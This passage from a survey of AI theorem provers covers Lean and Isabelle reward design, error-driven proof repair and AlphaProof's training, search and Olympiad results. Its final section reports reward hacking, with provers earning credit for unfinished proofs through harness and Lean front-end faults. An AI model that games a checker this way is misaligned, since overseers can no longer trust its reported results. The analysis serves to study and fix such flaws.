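The budgets are in different units, so the table is a poor guide to efficiency. It does show that the best result on PutnamBench rose from about 7 percent to more than 99 percent in nine months. PutnamBench now leaves even less room for improvement than miniF2F did when V2 appeared.

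Goedel-Prover-V2, a specialised model from the summer of 2025, solved nearly twice as many problems as DeepSeek's specialised model, with fewer attempts. The systems that solved hundreds of problems did more than have a single model write one proof after another. Hilbert, for example, pairs a general reasoning model, which works out the mathematics in ordinary language, with a specialised model that writes the Lean.

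Much of the progress came from such combinations, as ByteDance's provers show. *Seed-Prover*, released in July 2025, solved 201 of 657 PutnamBench problems on its lightest setting. By December, *Seed-Prover 1.5* had solved 580 of 660, or 87.9 percent. Its central model proves one lemma at a time and stores those that Lean accepts. It can also search Mathlib and run Python programs to test ideas. During reinforcement learning, its tool calls fell from about 15 per attempt to 10, and its attempts became about 40 percent shorter.

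With up to 64 attempts per problem, that model solved 359 of the 660 problems by itself. Another 221 required a larger system built around it, similar to V2's. One model writes a proof in ordinary language, a second turns it into a Lean outline, and the prover tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If the prover disproves a lemma, the second model revises the outline. If the prover can do neither, the system splits the lemma again.

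The model that writes the outlines is also trained with reinforcement learning, but Lean can't provide its whole reward. Lean can confirm that an outline fits together, but not that its unproved lemmas are true or easier than the original theorem, so the team used language models to judge this. An outline earned +1 if it had at least three lemmas, passed Lean's check and scored at least 0.7 out of 1 from the language models. Otherwise it earned −1.

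The specialised provers released in 2026 have new aims, now that the older benchmarks are nearly solved. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) concentrates on efficiency. Others have turned from competition mathematics to software, where they prove that a program meets its specification. Several of Goedel-Prover-V2's developers have built Goedel-Code-Prover for this purpose, and *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) pursues the same goal.

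## Can a checker teach more than pass or fail?

When Lean rejects a proof, it also reports the location and type of the first error, and often the goals that were open at that point. The reward for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 did not use this information, so a proof that failed on its last line received a reward of zero, just like one that failed on its first. Other teams have used it, either to reward individual tactics or as input for the model's next attempt. Including the errors in the input has brought the larger gains so far, though one recent search method did slightly better without them.

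### Outlines and repairs in Isabelle

A language model may have the right plan for a proof and still get the formal details wrong. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) therefore asks the model only for an outline. The method starts from a proof in ordinary language, written by a person or a language model. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, turns this draft into an Isabelle outline that states the main steps without proving them. Sledgehammer and eleven common tactics then try to prove each step, and Isabelle checks the result.

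One problem asks for a proof that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. The draft completes the square, and the outline follows it step by step:

0 ≤ (a − 5/28)²
0 ≤ a² − (10/28)a + (5/28)²
0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 25/28

The last line is the second line multiplied by 28, and since 25/28 is less than 1, the theorem follows. The hard part is thinking of 5/28. The rest is routine algebra, which suits automatic tools.

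On their own, Sledgehammer and the eleven tactics proved 20.9 percent of miniF2F's test half. With outlines based on human drafts, they proved 39.3 percent, and with outlines based on drafts by Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text, 38.9 percent. Jiang and colleagues did not train a model for this. They gave Codex three worked examples in each prompt and let it write up to 100 outlines per problem. The score fell from 39.3 to 30.3 percent when Codex had to write complete proofs instead of outlines, and to 34.0 percent when it wrote outlines without a draft.

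The method made no use of partial success. If the tools proved four steps out of five, the attempt counted as a failure and Codex never received the name of the step that had failed. (DeepSeek-Prover-V2 later did learn from such partial results.)

*Baldur* (First, Rabe and colleagues, 2023) uses the checker's error messages to repair failed proofs. One model writes a whole Isabelle proof at once. If Isabelle rejects it, a second model receives the theorem, the failed proof and the error message, and writes a new proof. To train the second model, the team ran the first on theorems that already had human proofs, collected its failed proofs and their error messages, and used the human proofs as the correct answers.

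The best version of *Baldur* without repair proved 47.9 percent of 6,336 Isabelle theorems. In a test with a smaller model, repair added 1.5 percentage points. *Baldur* was most useful when combined with Thor, the earlier system that called Sledgehammer in the middle of a proof. Thor alone had proved 57.0 percent, and the two together proved 65.7 percent.

### A reward for each tactic

GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, gives every token in a proof the same advantage. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used Lean's error reports to treat tactics differently. Lean can continue past an error and accept later tactics, but those tactics build on a broken proof. Kim and Yun therefore counted every tactic from the first error onwards as faulty. The score φ of a tactic is

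- 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof,
- −0.05 if Lean rejects the proof and the tactic comes before the first error,
- −0.1 if Lean rejects the proof and the tactic is at or after the first error.

Let r be the usual reward of 1 or 0 for the whole proof, and m the share of proofs in the group that Lean accepted. The advantage of a token is then

(r − m) / std(r) + (φ − m)

if it is the first token of a tactic, and just the first term, GRPO's ordinary advantage, for all other tokens. The first token usually belongs to the tactic's name, so the extra term mainly affects which tactic the model chooses.

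Kim and Yun used groups of four proofs. If Lean accepts one of the four, m is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The first token of each tactic in the accepted proof then gets 1.73 + 0.75 = 2.48. In a rejected proof, the first token of each tactic gets −0.58 − 0.30 = −0.88 before the error and −0.58 − 0.35 = −0.93 from the error onwards. Training therefore discourages the sound tactics in a failed proof almost as strongly as the faulty ones.

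The scores matter more when all four proofs fail. Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from such a group, but the extra term is still −0.1 for faulty tactics and −0.05 for the others, so training discourages the faulty ones twice as strongly.

The experiments used two seven-billion-parameter models: STP, a prover that trains partly on its own conjectures, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with further training on STP's data. Training each model on 10,000 theorems took less than a day on four graphics processors. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

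| Model and reward | miniF2F, 32 attempts | miniF2F, 64 attempts | ProofNet, 32 attempts | ProofNet, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP, no further training | 55.9 | 56.7 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
| STP, whole-proof reward | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| STP, with tactic scores | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| V1.5, no further training | 54.9 | 57.2 | 16.8 | 17.7 |
| V1.5, whole-proof reward | 55.3 | 57.4 | 16.8 | 17.6 |
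| V1.5, with tactic scores | 56.3 | 57.8 | 17.6 | 18.5 |

The tactic scores beat the whole-proof reward in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the eighth. The largest difference was 1.4 points, or about three problems on miniF2F. Many results varied by half a point or more between evaluations, so the benefit is probably real but small.

The position of the error may not explain the improvement. Kim and Yun also trained STP with a penalty of −0.1 for every tactic in a rejected proof, wherever the error was. This version solved 57.7 percent of miniF2F with 32 attempts and 58.7 percent with 64, about the same as the full method. On ProofNet it did about a point worse. Some of the gain on miniF2F may come from giving extra weight to the first token of each tactic. When Kim and Yun spread each tactic's score over all its tokens, most of the improvement with 64 attempts disappeared.

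The time Lean takes to check a proof can also influence training. Kim and Yun counted a proof as a failure if it took Lean longer than 15 seconds to check. A five-second limit worked worst because it rejected too many good proofs, but 15 seconds sometimes worked better than 30. They suggest that the 15-second limit encouraged the model to write shorter proofs.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, had less success with finer rewards. Their team, at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, gave accepted proofs an extra reward for one of three properties. With the plain reward for success or failure, their model solved 68.4 percent of miniF2F with 32 attempts. A reward based on the number of tactics brought this to 69.2 percent, one for using powerful automatic tactics to 68.0, and one for reducing the number of open goals to 67.2. (Ji and colleagues describe shorter proofs as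 better, but the formula they give adds the number of tactics, which would favour longer ones.)

These differences amount to two more problems solved, one fewer and three fewer, so they are weak evidence for or against any of the three. They also don't contradict Kim and Yun's result. Ji and colleagues added the extra rewards only to proofs that Lean had accepted. Those rewards could teach the model to prefer some correct proofs to others, but not where its failed proofs had gone wrong.

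The reward for reducing goals also shows how hard it is to measure progress. If a tactic changes the number of open goals from g_before to g_after, its score is

max(0, 1 − g_after / g_before).

A tactic that closes one of two goals scores 0.5, but a tactic that splits a goal into two easier ones scores 0, even if the split is the main idea of the proof. A tactic that achieves nothing also scores 0.

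### Why an accepted tactic may lead nowhere

Kim and Yun illustrate a limit of their own method with a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad. A function f from integers to integers satisfies

f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b))

for all integers a and b. The task is to show that f is either zero everywhere or of the form f(z) = 2z + c. Their trained model substituted nine pairs of small numbers for a and b, simplified the resulting equations and called `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic with integers. Lean reported its first error there, because `omega` cannot reason about an unknown function or a claim about all integers. Only `omega` received the larger penalty.

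But the proof had gone wrong earlier, with the substitutions. It is much more useful to leave an integer n unspecified and substitute a = 0 and b = n + 1, then a = 1 and b = n. The right-hand side is f(f(n + 1)) both times, so the left-hand sides must be equal:

f(0) + 2f(n + 1) = f(2) + 2f(n).

It follows that f(n + 1) − f(n) is the same for every n, so f(z) has the form kz + c, and the rest of the proof is short. Lean would accept both kinds of substitution because the equation holds for all integers. The model's nine equations were true but covered only a few particular values.

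When Lean accepts a tactic, it guarantees only that the step is logically valid. The step may add a true but useless fact, or rearrange the goal in a way that the next step reverses. It may also leave a false subgoal, as in the earlier example from optimization theory.

The theoretical argument that Kim and Yun give for their scores leaves this out. They take the value of an unfinished proof to be the chance that the model completes it without an error,

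V(s_t) = q(s_t) · q(s_{t+1}) · q(s_{t+2}) · ...,

where s_t is the proof after t tactics and q(s_t) is the probability that the next tactic contains no error. Each successful step removes a factor from the product, so V can never fall before the first error. In a real proof, a valid but bad step can reduce the chance of success to zero. Kim and Yun present the argument as a motivation for their rewards and don't claim that it guarantees good results.

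To measure progress, a system must determine whether a goal can be proved. The value functions of GPT-f and Evariste learned this from the outcomes of many searches, which required far more computation than getting Lean's response to a single tactic.

### Letting the model read the errors

An error message often contains enough information to fix a proof. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the theorem says that if x is irrational and y is a non-zero rational number, then xy is irrational. The model knew the right library theorem, but first converted the assumption y ≠ 0 into a statement about y as a real number:

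```lean
have hy : (y : ℝ) ≠ 0 := by exact_mod_cast h
```

Lean rejected the proof and reported that the library theorem needed y ≠ 0 for the rational number y. The model replaced the line with

```lean
have hy : y ≠ 0 := h
```

and Lean accepted the new proof. A reward of zero would have told the model only that something was wrong.

Ji and colleagues trained existing provers to correct failed proofs using Lean's error messages. To create examples, they had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite failed proofs using these messages and kept the rewrites that Lean accepted. The provers trained on about 7,000 examples of corrections and correct first attempts, followed by reinforcement learning in which they could read Lean's response and try again. They were not trained to predict the text of Lean's messages, so they learned to respond to errors without learning to write the messages themselves.

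The version based on a small Kimina-Prover model solved 68.4 percent of miniF2F with 32 attempts, up from 63.1 percent before the training. Reinforcement learning without error messages reached only 65.5 percent. Most of the improvement came from the corrections. The trained model solved 64.7 percent with its first proofs, 68.4 percent after one round of corrections, and 69.2 percent after two more. The version based on the stronger DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B improved only from 75.6 to 76.6 percent, and further rounds of corrections did not help.

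Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Goedel-Prover-V2* that stronger models can benefit too. Their prover writes a proof and, if Lean rejects it, tries to correct it up to twice. In the reinforcement learning stage, half of the training inputs were for writing a new proof and half for correcting one. With 32 attempts per problem, corrections raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on miniF2F from 88.1 to 90.4 percent and the eight-billion-parameter model's from 84.6 to 86.7 percent. On PutnamBench, the larger model went from solving 43 problems to solving 57.

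An attempt with two corrections can contain three proofs, so extra tries alone would have produced some of this gain. Without corrections, going from 32 to 1,024 attempts raised the larger model's miniF2F score by 3.7 points. If every doubling helped equally, tripling the number of attempts would add about 1.2 points, roughly half of what the corrections added. Lin and colleagues also allowed only modestly more tokens for an attempt with corrections (40,000) than for a single proof (30,000).

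Meituan reported larger gains with *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a model with 560 billion parameters that uses about 27 billion at a time. The model can call Lean while working on a proof, and Lean returns the errors and their locations. When the model could not solve a problem in one attempt, the team created training examples by taking the failed proof with the fewest errors and letting the model continue from there with Lean's help.

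The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved with a budget of 32. In the last row, the model first writes an outline with unproved lemmas and then proves each one, much as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with its subgoals.

| Method | miniF2F | ProofNet | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs, without calling Lean | 84.4 | 19.9 | 4.9 |
| Whole proofs, with calls to Lean | 90.2 | 36.1 | 10.4 |
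| Outlines, with calls to Lean | 93.9 | 47.3 | 28.9 |

For the middle row, the budget is the number of attempts multiplied by the average number of calls to Lean in each. With a budget of 32, a model that calls Lean four times per attempt gets only eight attempts. By revising its proofs, it still solved about 14 more miniF2F problems than it did with 32 independent attempts, and more than twice as many PutnamBench problems.

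The plain score of 84.4 percent was not especially high, since the much smaller Goedel-Prover-V2 had reached 88.1 percent with 32 attempts. LongCat-Flash-Prover had trained extensively to work with Lean, so the first row may understate what a model of its size could do if trained only to write proofs unaided.

### A search that never shows the model an error

Vamshi and Yang kept Lean's error messages out of the model's input because the messages take up more and more space as a search gets deeper. Their tree search uses Lean only to count how many complete proofs pass. It reached 87.1 percent on miniF2F with the eight-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 and a budget of 256 proof attempts.

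The new search was compared with Prover Agent, which includes Lean's error messages in the model's input. Using the same model and a budget of 260, Prover Agent solved 86.2 percent of the problems. With DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the new search solved 82.6 percent and Prover Agent solved 81.7 percent. These scores are averages over five runs that varied little, so the difference of about two problems is probably not due to chance.

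Both methods did better than plain sampling, by 1.5 to 2.4 points with the Goedel model and by 3.5 to 4.4 points with the DeepSeek model. So a system that read the errors could also get most of the gain. Because the two methods also search differently, the comparison can't show what the error messages contributed. To keep the test uniform, Vamshi and Yang had also turned off Goedel-Prover-V2's self-correction mode, the skill Lin and colleagues had trained.

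Comparing the 87.1 percent with the scores that Lin and colleagues published can't settle the matter either, because the two teams used different versions of Lean. Vamshi and Yang cite a test in which the larger Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 90 percent of miniF2F with an older version of Lean's library and 80 percent with a newer one. That difference is several times larger than the effect of self-correction.

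The search also relied on a language model's rating of each step. At a budget of 32, it solved 84.2 percent with both Lean's part of the score and the rating, but 81.6 percent with the rating alone, slightly less than plain sampling. The solve rate rose to 86.1 percent when DeepSeek's prover rated the steps instead of Goedel's.

Lean's part of the score also avoids the problem in the olympiad example. It depends on whether complete proofs based on a step succeed, so a valid but useless step doesn't raise it unless the model finds a proof anyway. It therefore measures progress better than Lean's acceptance of a single tactic, but it takes much more compute. At a budget of 256, the search generated 16 complete proofs to score each step, while an error message requires only one failed check.

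## How did AlphaProof reach Olympiad problems?

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof proves theorems one tactic at a time, using a policy, a value function and a tree search, much as Evariste did. It differs mainly in scale. AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal statements, compared with about 30,000 for Polu and colleagues' model. For the hardest problems, it also had a second round of training on variants of each problem. In July 2024 it solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Until then, according to Hubert and colleagues, the best systems could usually solve only a small fraction of the easiest past IMO problems.

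### Starting from human text and proofs

AlphaProof uses an encoder-decoder network with three billion parameters. The encoder reads the goals and assumptions as Lean prints them. The decoder acts as the policy and generates six candidate tactics at a time. A value function on top of the encoder estimates how many more tactics the proof needs.

The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, going through them roughly 50 times. The team left out all Lean code so the network could not memorise formal proofs of the test problems. The network then learned Lean from about 300,000 examples in Mathlib, each pairing a proof state with the tactic a person used there. The team also used the lengths of these human proofs to set the value function's first estimates.

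This fine-tuning took only about ten TPU-days. The main training loop took about 80,000, equivalent to 4,000 TPUs running for 20 days.

### Turning a million problems into 80 million

A prover needs many different statements to practise on, unlike a Go program, which can start every game from the same empty board. People had formalised far too few, so the AlphaProof team gathered about a million problems in ordinary language and trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's general language model, to translate them into Lean.

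Specialists first translated about 2,500 problems by hand and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them. Gemini imitated those 50 to produce reasoning for the rest, which gave about 7,000 examples. The translator then made repeated attempts at problems that already had a correct translation, and a version of AlphaProof with little computing time tried to prove each attempt equivalent to the correct statement. Attempts that passed joined the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples. Proof checking therefore helped train the translator as well as the prover. However, any two true statements are equivalent in this sense, so a wrong translation can pass if the prover can prove both statements.

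Just before the 2024 Olympiad, the translator correctly translated 60 percent of a sample of 50 IMO problems on the first try. Its success rate was 81 percent in algebra and 33 percent in combinatorics.

The team kept an average of about 80 different translations of each problem, and retranslated the whole collection as the translator improved. If a problem asked for an answer ("Find all n such that..."), the translator put a plausible answer into the formal statement. Producing the 80 million statements took about 100,000 TPU-days over the project, more than the main training loop.

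### Why AlphaProof also tries to disprove statements

Many of the statements were bound to be false because so many translations were imperfect and so many answers were guessed. Like DeepSeek-Prover, AlphaProof therefore tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, but it chooses between the two at random for each attempt, with equal probability.

AlphaProof disproves a statement by proving its negation. For example, take the statement that n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n. Its negation is that n² + n + 41 is not prime for some n. The proof can use n = 40, since 40² + 40 + 41 is 1,681, or 41².

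A disproof is an ordinary Lean proof and joins the training data like any other, so even a bad translation can teach the network something. AlphaProof never returns to a statement it has disproved. Over the main training loop, the share of statements it had proved or disproved rose steadily, until only a fraction remained undecided.

### A penalty for every tactic

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 gets a reward of 1 for a complete proof, while AlphaProof gets a reward of −1 for every tactic it applies, so shorter proofs score higher. The value of a goal is the total reward from that goal to the end of the proof, so a goal that needs four more tactics has a value of −4.

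When a tactic splits a goal into independent subgoals, the obvious choice would be to add up their values. AlphaProof uses only the lowest value, which belongs to the longest branch. Two examples show the difference:

| Tactics in the two branches | Value by the longest branch | Value by the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 | −7 | −10 |
| 5 and 5 | −5 | −10 |

(The goal before the split is worth one less in each case, because the splitting tactic also costs 1.)

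The two splits are equally good under the sum, but the even split is better under AlphaProof's rule. Hubert and colleagues say this encourages the system to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty. A longer proof can even score higher than a shorter one under this rule. Two branches of six tactics each score −6, while branches of one and seven tactics score −7, although the first proof uses twelve tactics and the second uses eight.

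Longer proofs of this kind are worth accepting because two medium branches are much easier to find than one short branch and one long one. With six candidate tactics at each goal, there are 6^7, or about 280,000, possible paths of seven tactics, but only 7,776 of five.

### A search that turns to the hardest subgoal

AlphaProof's search follows the same three steps as Evariste's: selection, expansion and back-propagation. At a goal g, it selects the tactic t with the highest value of

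Q(g, t) + c · P(t | g)^(1/τ) · √N(g) / (1 + N(g, t)),

where the symbols mean the same as in Evariste's formula, except for τ, which weakens the influence of the policy's probabilities, and c, which grows slowly with the number of visits to g. If the search estimates that finishing the proof of g will take k tactics, counting t itself, then

Q(g, t) = 0.99^(k − 1).

A tactic has a Q of 1 if it closes the goal at once, 0.96 if it starts a five-tactic proof, and 0.61 if it starts a fifty-tactic proof.

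In their supplement, Hubert and colleagues report setting τ to 200, which nearly evens out the policy's probabilities in the formula. A tactic with a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.997, and one with 0.001 still gets 0.966. The policy therefore influences the search mostly by proposing tactics and hardly at all by ranking them.

Six tactics may not be enough for an important goal, so the policy samples more, six at a time, as visits to the goal accumulate. With the published settings, this first happens after about 2,150 visits. The search can therefore try more options at the goals it visits often, without sampling extra tactics everywhere.

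AlphaProof differs from Evariste in how it searches subgoals that all need proofs, which form the "AND" part of an AND-OR tree. Evariste followed all the subgoals of a tactic at once and multiplied their values. AlphaProof follows one at a time and favours the unproved subgoal that looks hardest, by replacing Q with 1 − Q in the formula. If that subgoal can't be proved, the split is useless, so it makes sense to find out early. The value that goes back up the tree is again the lowest among the subgoals.

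AlphaProof keeps a single search tree for the whole attempt and can return to any part of it until it finds a proof or runs out of budget. It never commits to a tactic, whereas a chess program has to commit to a move and then search again from the new position. Lean's ordinary command-line program then checks the finished proof from scratch, and a further check confirms that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

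### Which problem should it try next?

During training, a program called the matchmaker decides which statements to attempt and how much search each one gets. It gives full priority to statements that are new, that have had fewer than eight attempts, or that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. A statement that AlphaProof has failed to prove in every recent attempt gets a tenth of that priority, and one that it has proved twelve times in a row gets a thousandth.

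DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 was also trained on theorems it solved only sometimes, but Xin and colleagues chose those theorems once, before reinforcement learning began, whereas the matchmaker updates its priorities after every attempt. The matchmaker also keeps hard statements in the collection and gives them more search. The first attempt gets 250 simulations, or passes through the three steps of the search. Each recent failure raises that budget by 17 percent, to about 1,200 after ten failures, up to a limit of 16,000.

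AlphaProof trains only on completed proofs and disproofs. The policy learns to predict each tactic in them, and the value function learns to predict how many tactics remain. Nine-tenths of the examples in each batch come from AlphaProof's own proofs and one-tenth from Mathlib. As with DeepHOL, this reinforcement learning is close to expert iteration. The penalty of −1 affects the probability of a tactic only through the value function, which steers the search towards shorter proofs for the policy to imitate.

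AlphaProof's value function is trained only on goals that have a proof, whereas those of GPT-f and Evariste also learned from goals that the search failed to prove. Hubert and colleagues don't report a test of this choice, so it is unclear whether it helped or the amount of training made up for its drawbacks.

Training made the search far more efficient. By the end, AlphaProof could solve about 30 percent of past IMO problems with 300 simulations each, a level earlier versions of the network couldn't reach even with vastly more search.

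### Training on variants of a single problem

When AlphaProof can't solve a problem by search alone, it uses test-time reinforcement learning, generating many related problems and training on them as well as the original.

Gemini writes most of the variants, guided by 791 pairs of a problem and a variant. It may simplify the problem, generalise it, propose a lemma, look for an analogy or write out a possible step of the proof. For the earlier problem of showing that ab ≤ 1 if a² + b² = 2, a simpler variant might add the assumption that a = b. A more general one might replace 2 with 2c and 1 with c. A possible lemma is 2ab ≤ a² + b², which almost finishes the proof.

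A separate program makes systematic changes to the problem's assumptions and conclusion. Lean checks that every variant is a well-formed statement, and promising ones become starting points for more variants, for up to 15 rounds. This produces hundreds of thousands of variants of one problem. Some will be false, but this matters little because the system can also disprove statements.

A copy of the trained network then repeats the training loop on the original problem and its variants instead of the general collection. The matchmaker starts with 125 simulations per search, fewer than before, but doubles that number after each failure. Work on the variants stops once the network proves the original problem.

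Like the subgoals in DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the variants form a curriculum built around a hard theorem. But a variant can help without being a step in the theorem's proof, just by training the network in a technique that the proof also requires.

### What more computation buys

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on a corrected version of miniF2F, 189 PutnamBench problems kept out of training, and a new benchmark called formal-imo. Formal-imo has 258 past IMO problems, formalised by experts, and leaves out geometry because Mathlib lacked many of the necessary concepts. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with different amounts of computation per problem, not counting the main training.

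| Method and budget per problem | miniF2F, test half | formal-imo | PutnamBench, held-out part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

Even with its smallest compute budget, two minutes on one chip, AlphaProof beat earlier provers. On the same PutnamBench problems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved 5.3 percent and Kimina-Prover 1.6 percent. Most of AlphaProof's strength therefore came from the main training.

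Test-time training raised the share of problems solved on the two harder benchmarks by about 15 percentage points over the 12-hour search, but it used 500 TPU-days, a thousand times as much computation. Each tenfold increase in computation added a little over four points for search between 2 TPU-minutes and 12 TPU-hours, and about five for test-time training from there to 500 TPU-days. The largest search in these results took 12 TPU-hours, so they don't show how many problems search alone would have solved with hundreds of TPU-days. If its gains had started to flatten out, as they often do, test-time training would clearly have been the better use of the computation.

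The last two rows also measure something different from the first two, because the network had practised on the test statements themselves, though without seeing any proofs of them. The same is true of Evariste's 82.6 percent on Metamath. Such a score may be exactly the right measure for someone who wants a particular theorem proved.

The gains were uneven across subjects. With 500 TPU-days per problem, AlphaProof solved 75.7 percent of the number theory problems in formal-imo and 72.6 percent of the algebra problems, but only 20.3 percent of the combinatorics problems. Poor translations may be part of the reason. The translator also did worst on combinatorics, so AlphaProof would have had fewer realistic problems to train on.

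### The 2024 Olympiad

The IMO sets six problems over two days. For the 2024 competition, the team stopped the main training and fixed all of AlphaProof's settings before the problems came out. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, who had agreed to judge the solutions, had told the team they cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal problems, not whether it could do the translation itself.

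The hand translation probably made little difference to the score. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly formalised problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof later solved. Even the experts failed to formalise problem 5 on the first day.

Four of the five problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. The formal statement had to include the answer, so Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the help of Python programs, proposed 500 candidates for each problem. The correct answer was always among them. AlphaProof then tried for up to ten minutes to disprove each candidate. It eliminated 99 percent of the wrong answers to problem 1, 98 percent of those to problem 2 and 7 percent of those to problem 6.

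The nature of the problems probably explains the gap. Problem 1 asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + ... + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down to an integer. The answer is the even integers. A wrong guess such as "all integers" fails on a single example, because α = 1 and n = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3. Problem 6 asks for the largest number of different values that a certain expression can take, over a whole class of functions. The answer is 2. To disprove a guess of 3, one has to show that no function in the class gives more than two values, which is the hard part of the original problem.

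AlphaProof applied test-time training to the remaining candidates and proved problems 1, 2 and 6, taking two to three days for each. Human contestants have nine hours for all six problems. Gowers and Myers gave each proof full marks. Only five contestants solved problem 6, the hardest of the year. AlphaProof did not solve the two combinatorics problems, 3 and 5.

AlphaGeometry 2, a separate Google system, handled the geometry problem. Together the two systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the result on 25 July as the first time that AI had reached a medal standard. AlphaProof earned 21 of the points and depended on another model to guess the answers. Its proofs are still impressive, because nearly every contestant failed to prove that the answer to problem 6 is 2, even though guessing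 it takes no great insight.

### From prover to tool

By 2026, Google DeepMind was using AlphaProof as a tool for a general language model. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro plans a proof and edits a Lean file, marking gaps with `sorry`. Gemini can send any gap to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. In the most elaborate version, many copies of Gemini also share a pool of unfinished proofs, which a cheaper model ranks by how promising they look.

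The team ran this version on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, or closely related to theirs. It solved nine, for a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences.

One of the Erdős problems, open since 1996, shows how Gemini and AlphaProof worked together. Let A be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and let B be the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether sums of a number from A and a number from B always make up at least some fixed share of the integers up to N, once N is large. Gemini predicted that they don't, and divided the proof into four parts. AlphaProof proved three of them but not the last, which contained the main difficulty. Gemini then split that part into smaller lemmas, including one about powers of 3 that lie close to powers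 of 4. After a few more revisions, AlphaProof proved the rest.

In a later comparison, a basic agent with only Gemini and Lean's error messages, without AlphaProof, also solved all nine Erdős problems. AlphaProof by itself, using only tree search, solved none of them. On the six problems for which the researchers plotted costs, adding AlphaProof to the basic agent saved money on two and made no clear difference on the other four. The most elaborate version was two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest problems but cost more on the rest.

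This test didn't include AlphaProof's test-time training, its best method for hard problems. The elaborate version had also already solved the nine problems, so the comparison can't show whether the basic agent would have found the same nine among the 353. Still, a general model without AlphaProof's special training solved problems that AlphaProof did not solve in this test. Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute this to the rapid improvement of language models and to Lean's feedback, and they expect the more elaborate system's advantage to shrink.

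AlphaProof's searches in this work used 27.5 TPU-hours per problem, which cost about $60. At the same rate, 500 TPU-days of test-time training would cost about $26,000 per problem, and the main training loop would cost about $4 million. The network seems to have changed little since the Nature paper. The version tested in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark of open and solved research problems, was only slightly updated and still had three billion parameters.

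Google DeepMind has since used the AlphaProof name for work on software. Kohli and Chaudhuri announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (November 2026) that AlphaProof Code agents had written more than three million lines of Lean proof about the messaging app Signal. The proofs verify the app's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions, where a programming error could undermine a sound design. They cover a smaller test program for one-to-one conversations, not Signal's whole code library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

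## Can a model earn the reward without proving the theorem?

A model can get credit for a proof that doesn't prove the theorem, and at least two provers have learned to do this. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing the task the reward is supposed to measure. The model doesn't need to intend to cheat. If one such attempt happens to pass the check, training makes similar attempts more likely, just as it would for a real proof.

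Lean's kernel was not at fault in either case, but it is only one part of the software that produces the reward. Lean's front end reads the file, runs the tactics and passes the resulting proof terms to the kernel. A script then reads Lean's messages and turns them into a reward of 1 or 0. Other rules determine which parts of the file the model may change. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that Lean's guarantee covers only the kernel's verdict that a given proof establishes a given formal statement. A false success can come from a proof that never reached the kernel, or from a statement that the model changed.

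The software that connects provers to Lean has also had faults. Many provers run Lean through a program called the REPL, which executes one tactic at a time. Kripner and Straka report that the REPL originally didn't have the kernel check everything a tactic produced, so it sometimes accepted proofs that Lean would reject. A later version checks the whole proof term after every tactic, which stopped the false acceptances but could also reject valid proofs that split into branches. They wrote a new check to avoid both problems, and they still run every finished proof through Lean directly.

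### A fault that looked like a skill

The small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 appeared to solve 13 PutnamBench problems that the large version did not. The small model often used certain lemmas about cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, and the large model never did. Ren and colleagues attributed the 13 solutions to this technique, which they presented as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning.

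Lean users soon found that some of the proofs were unfinished. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, a discussion on the Lean community's chat server, Rute (2025) counted at least three, one for miniF2F and two by the small model for PutnamBench. They contained a library-search tactic that can leave a gap, much like `sorry`. Lean normally reports such a gap, but under certain conditions the front end of Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, gave no warning and never sent the theorem to the kernel.

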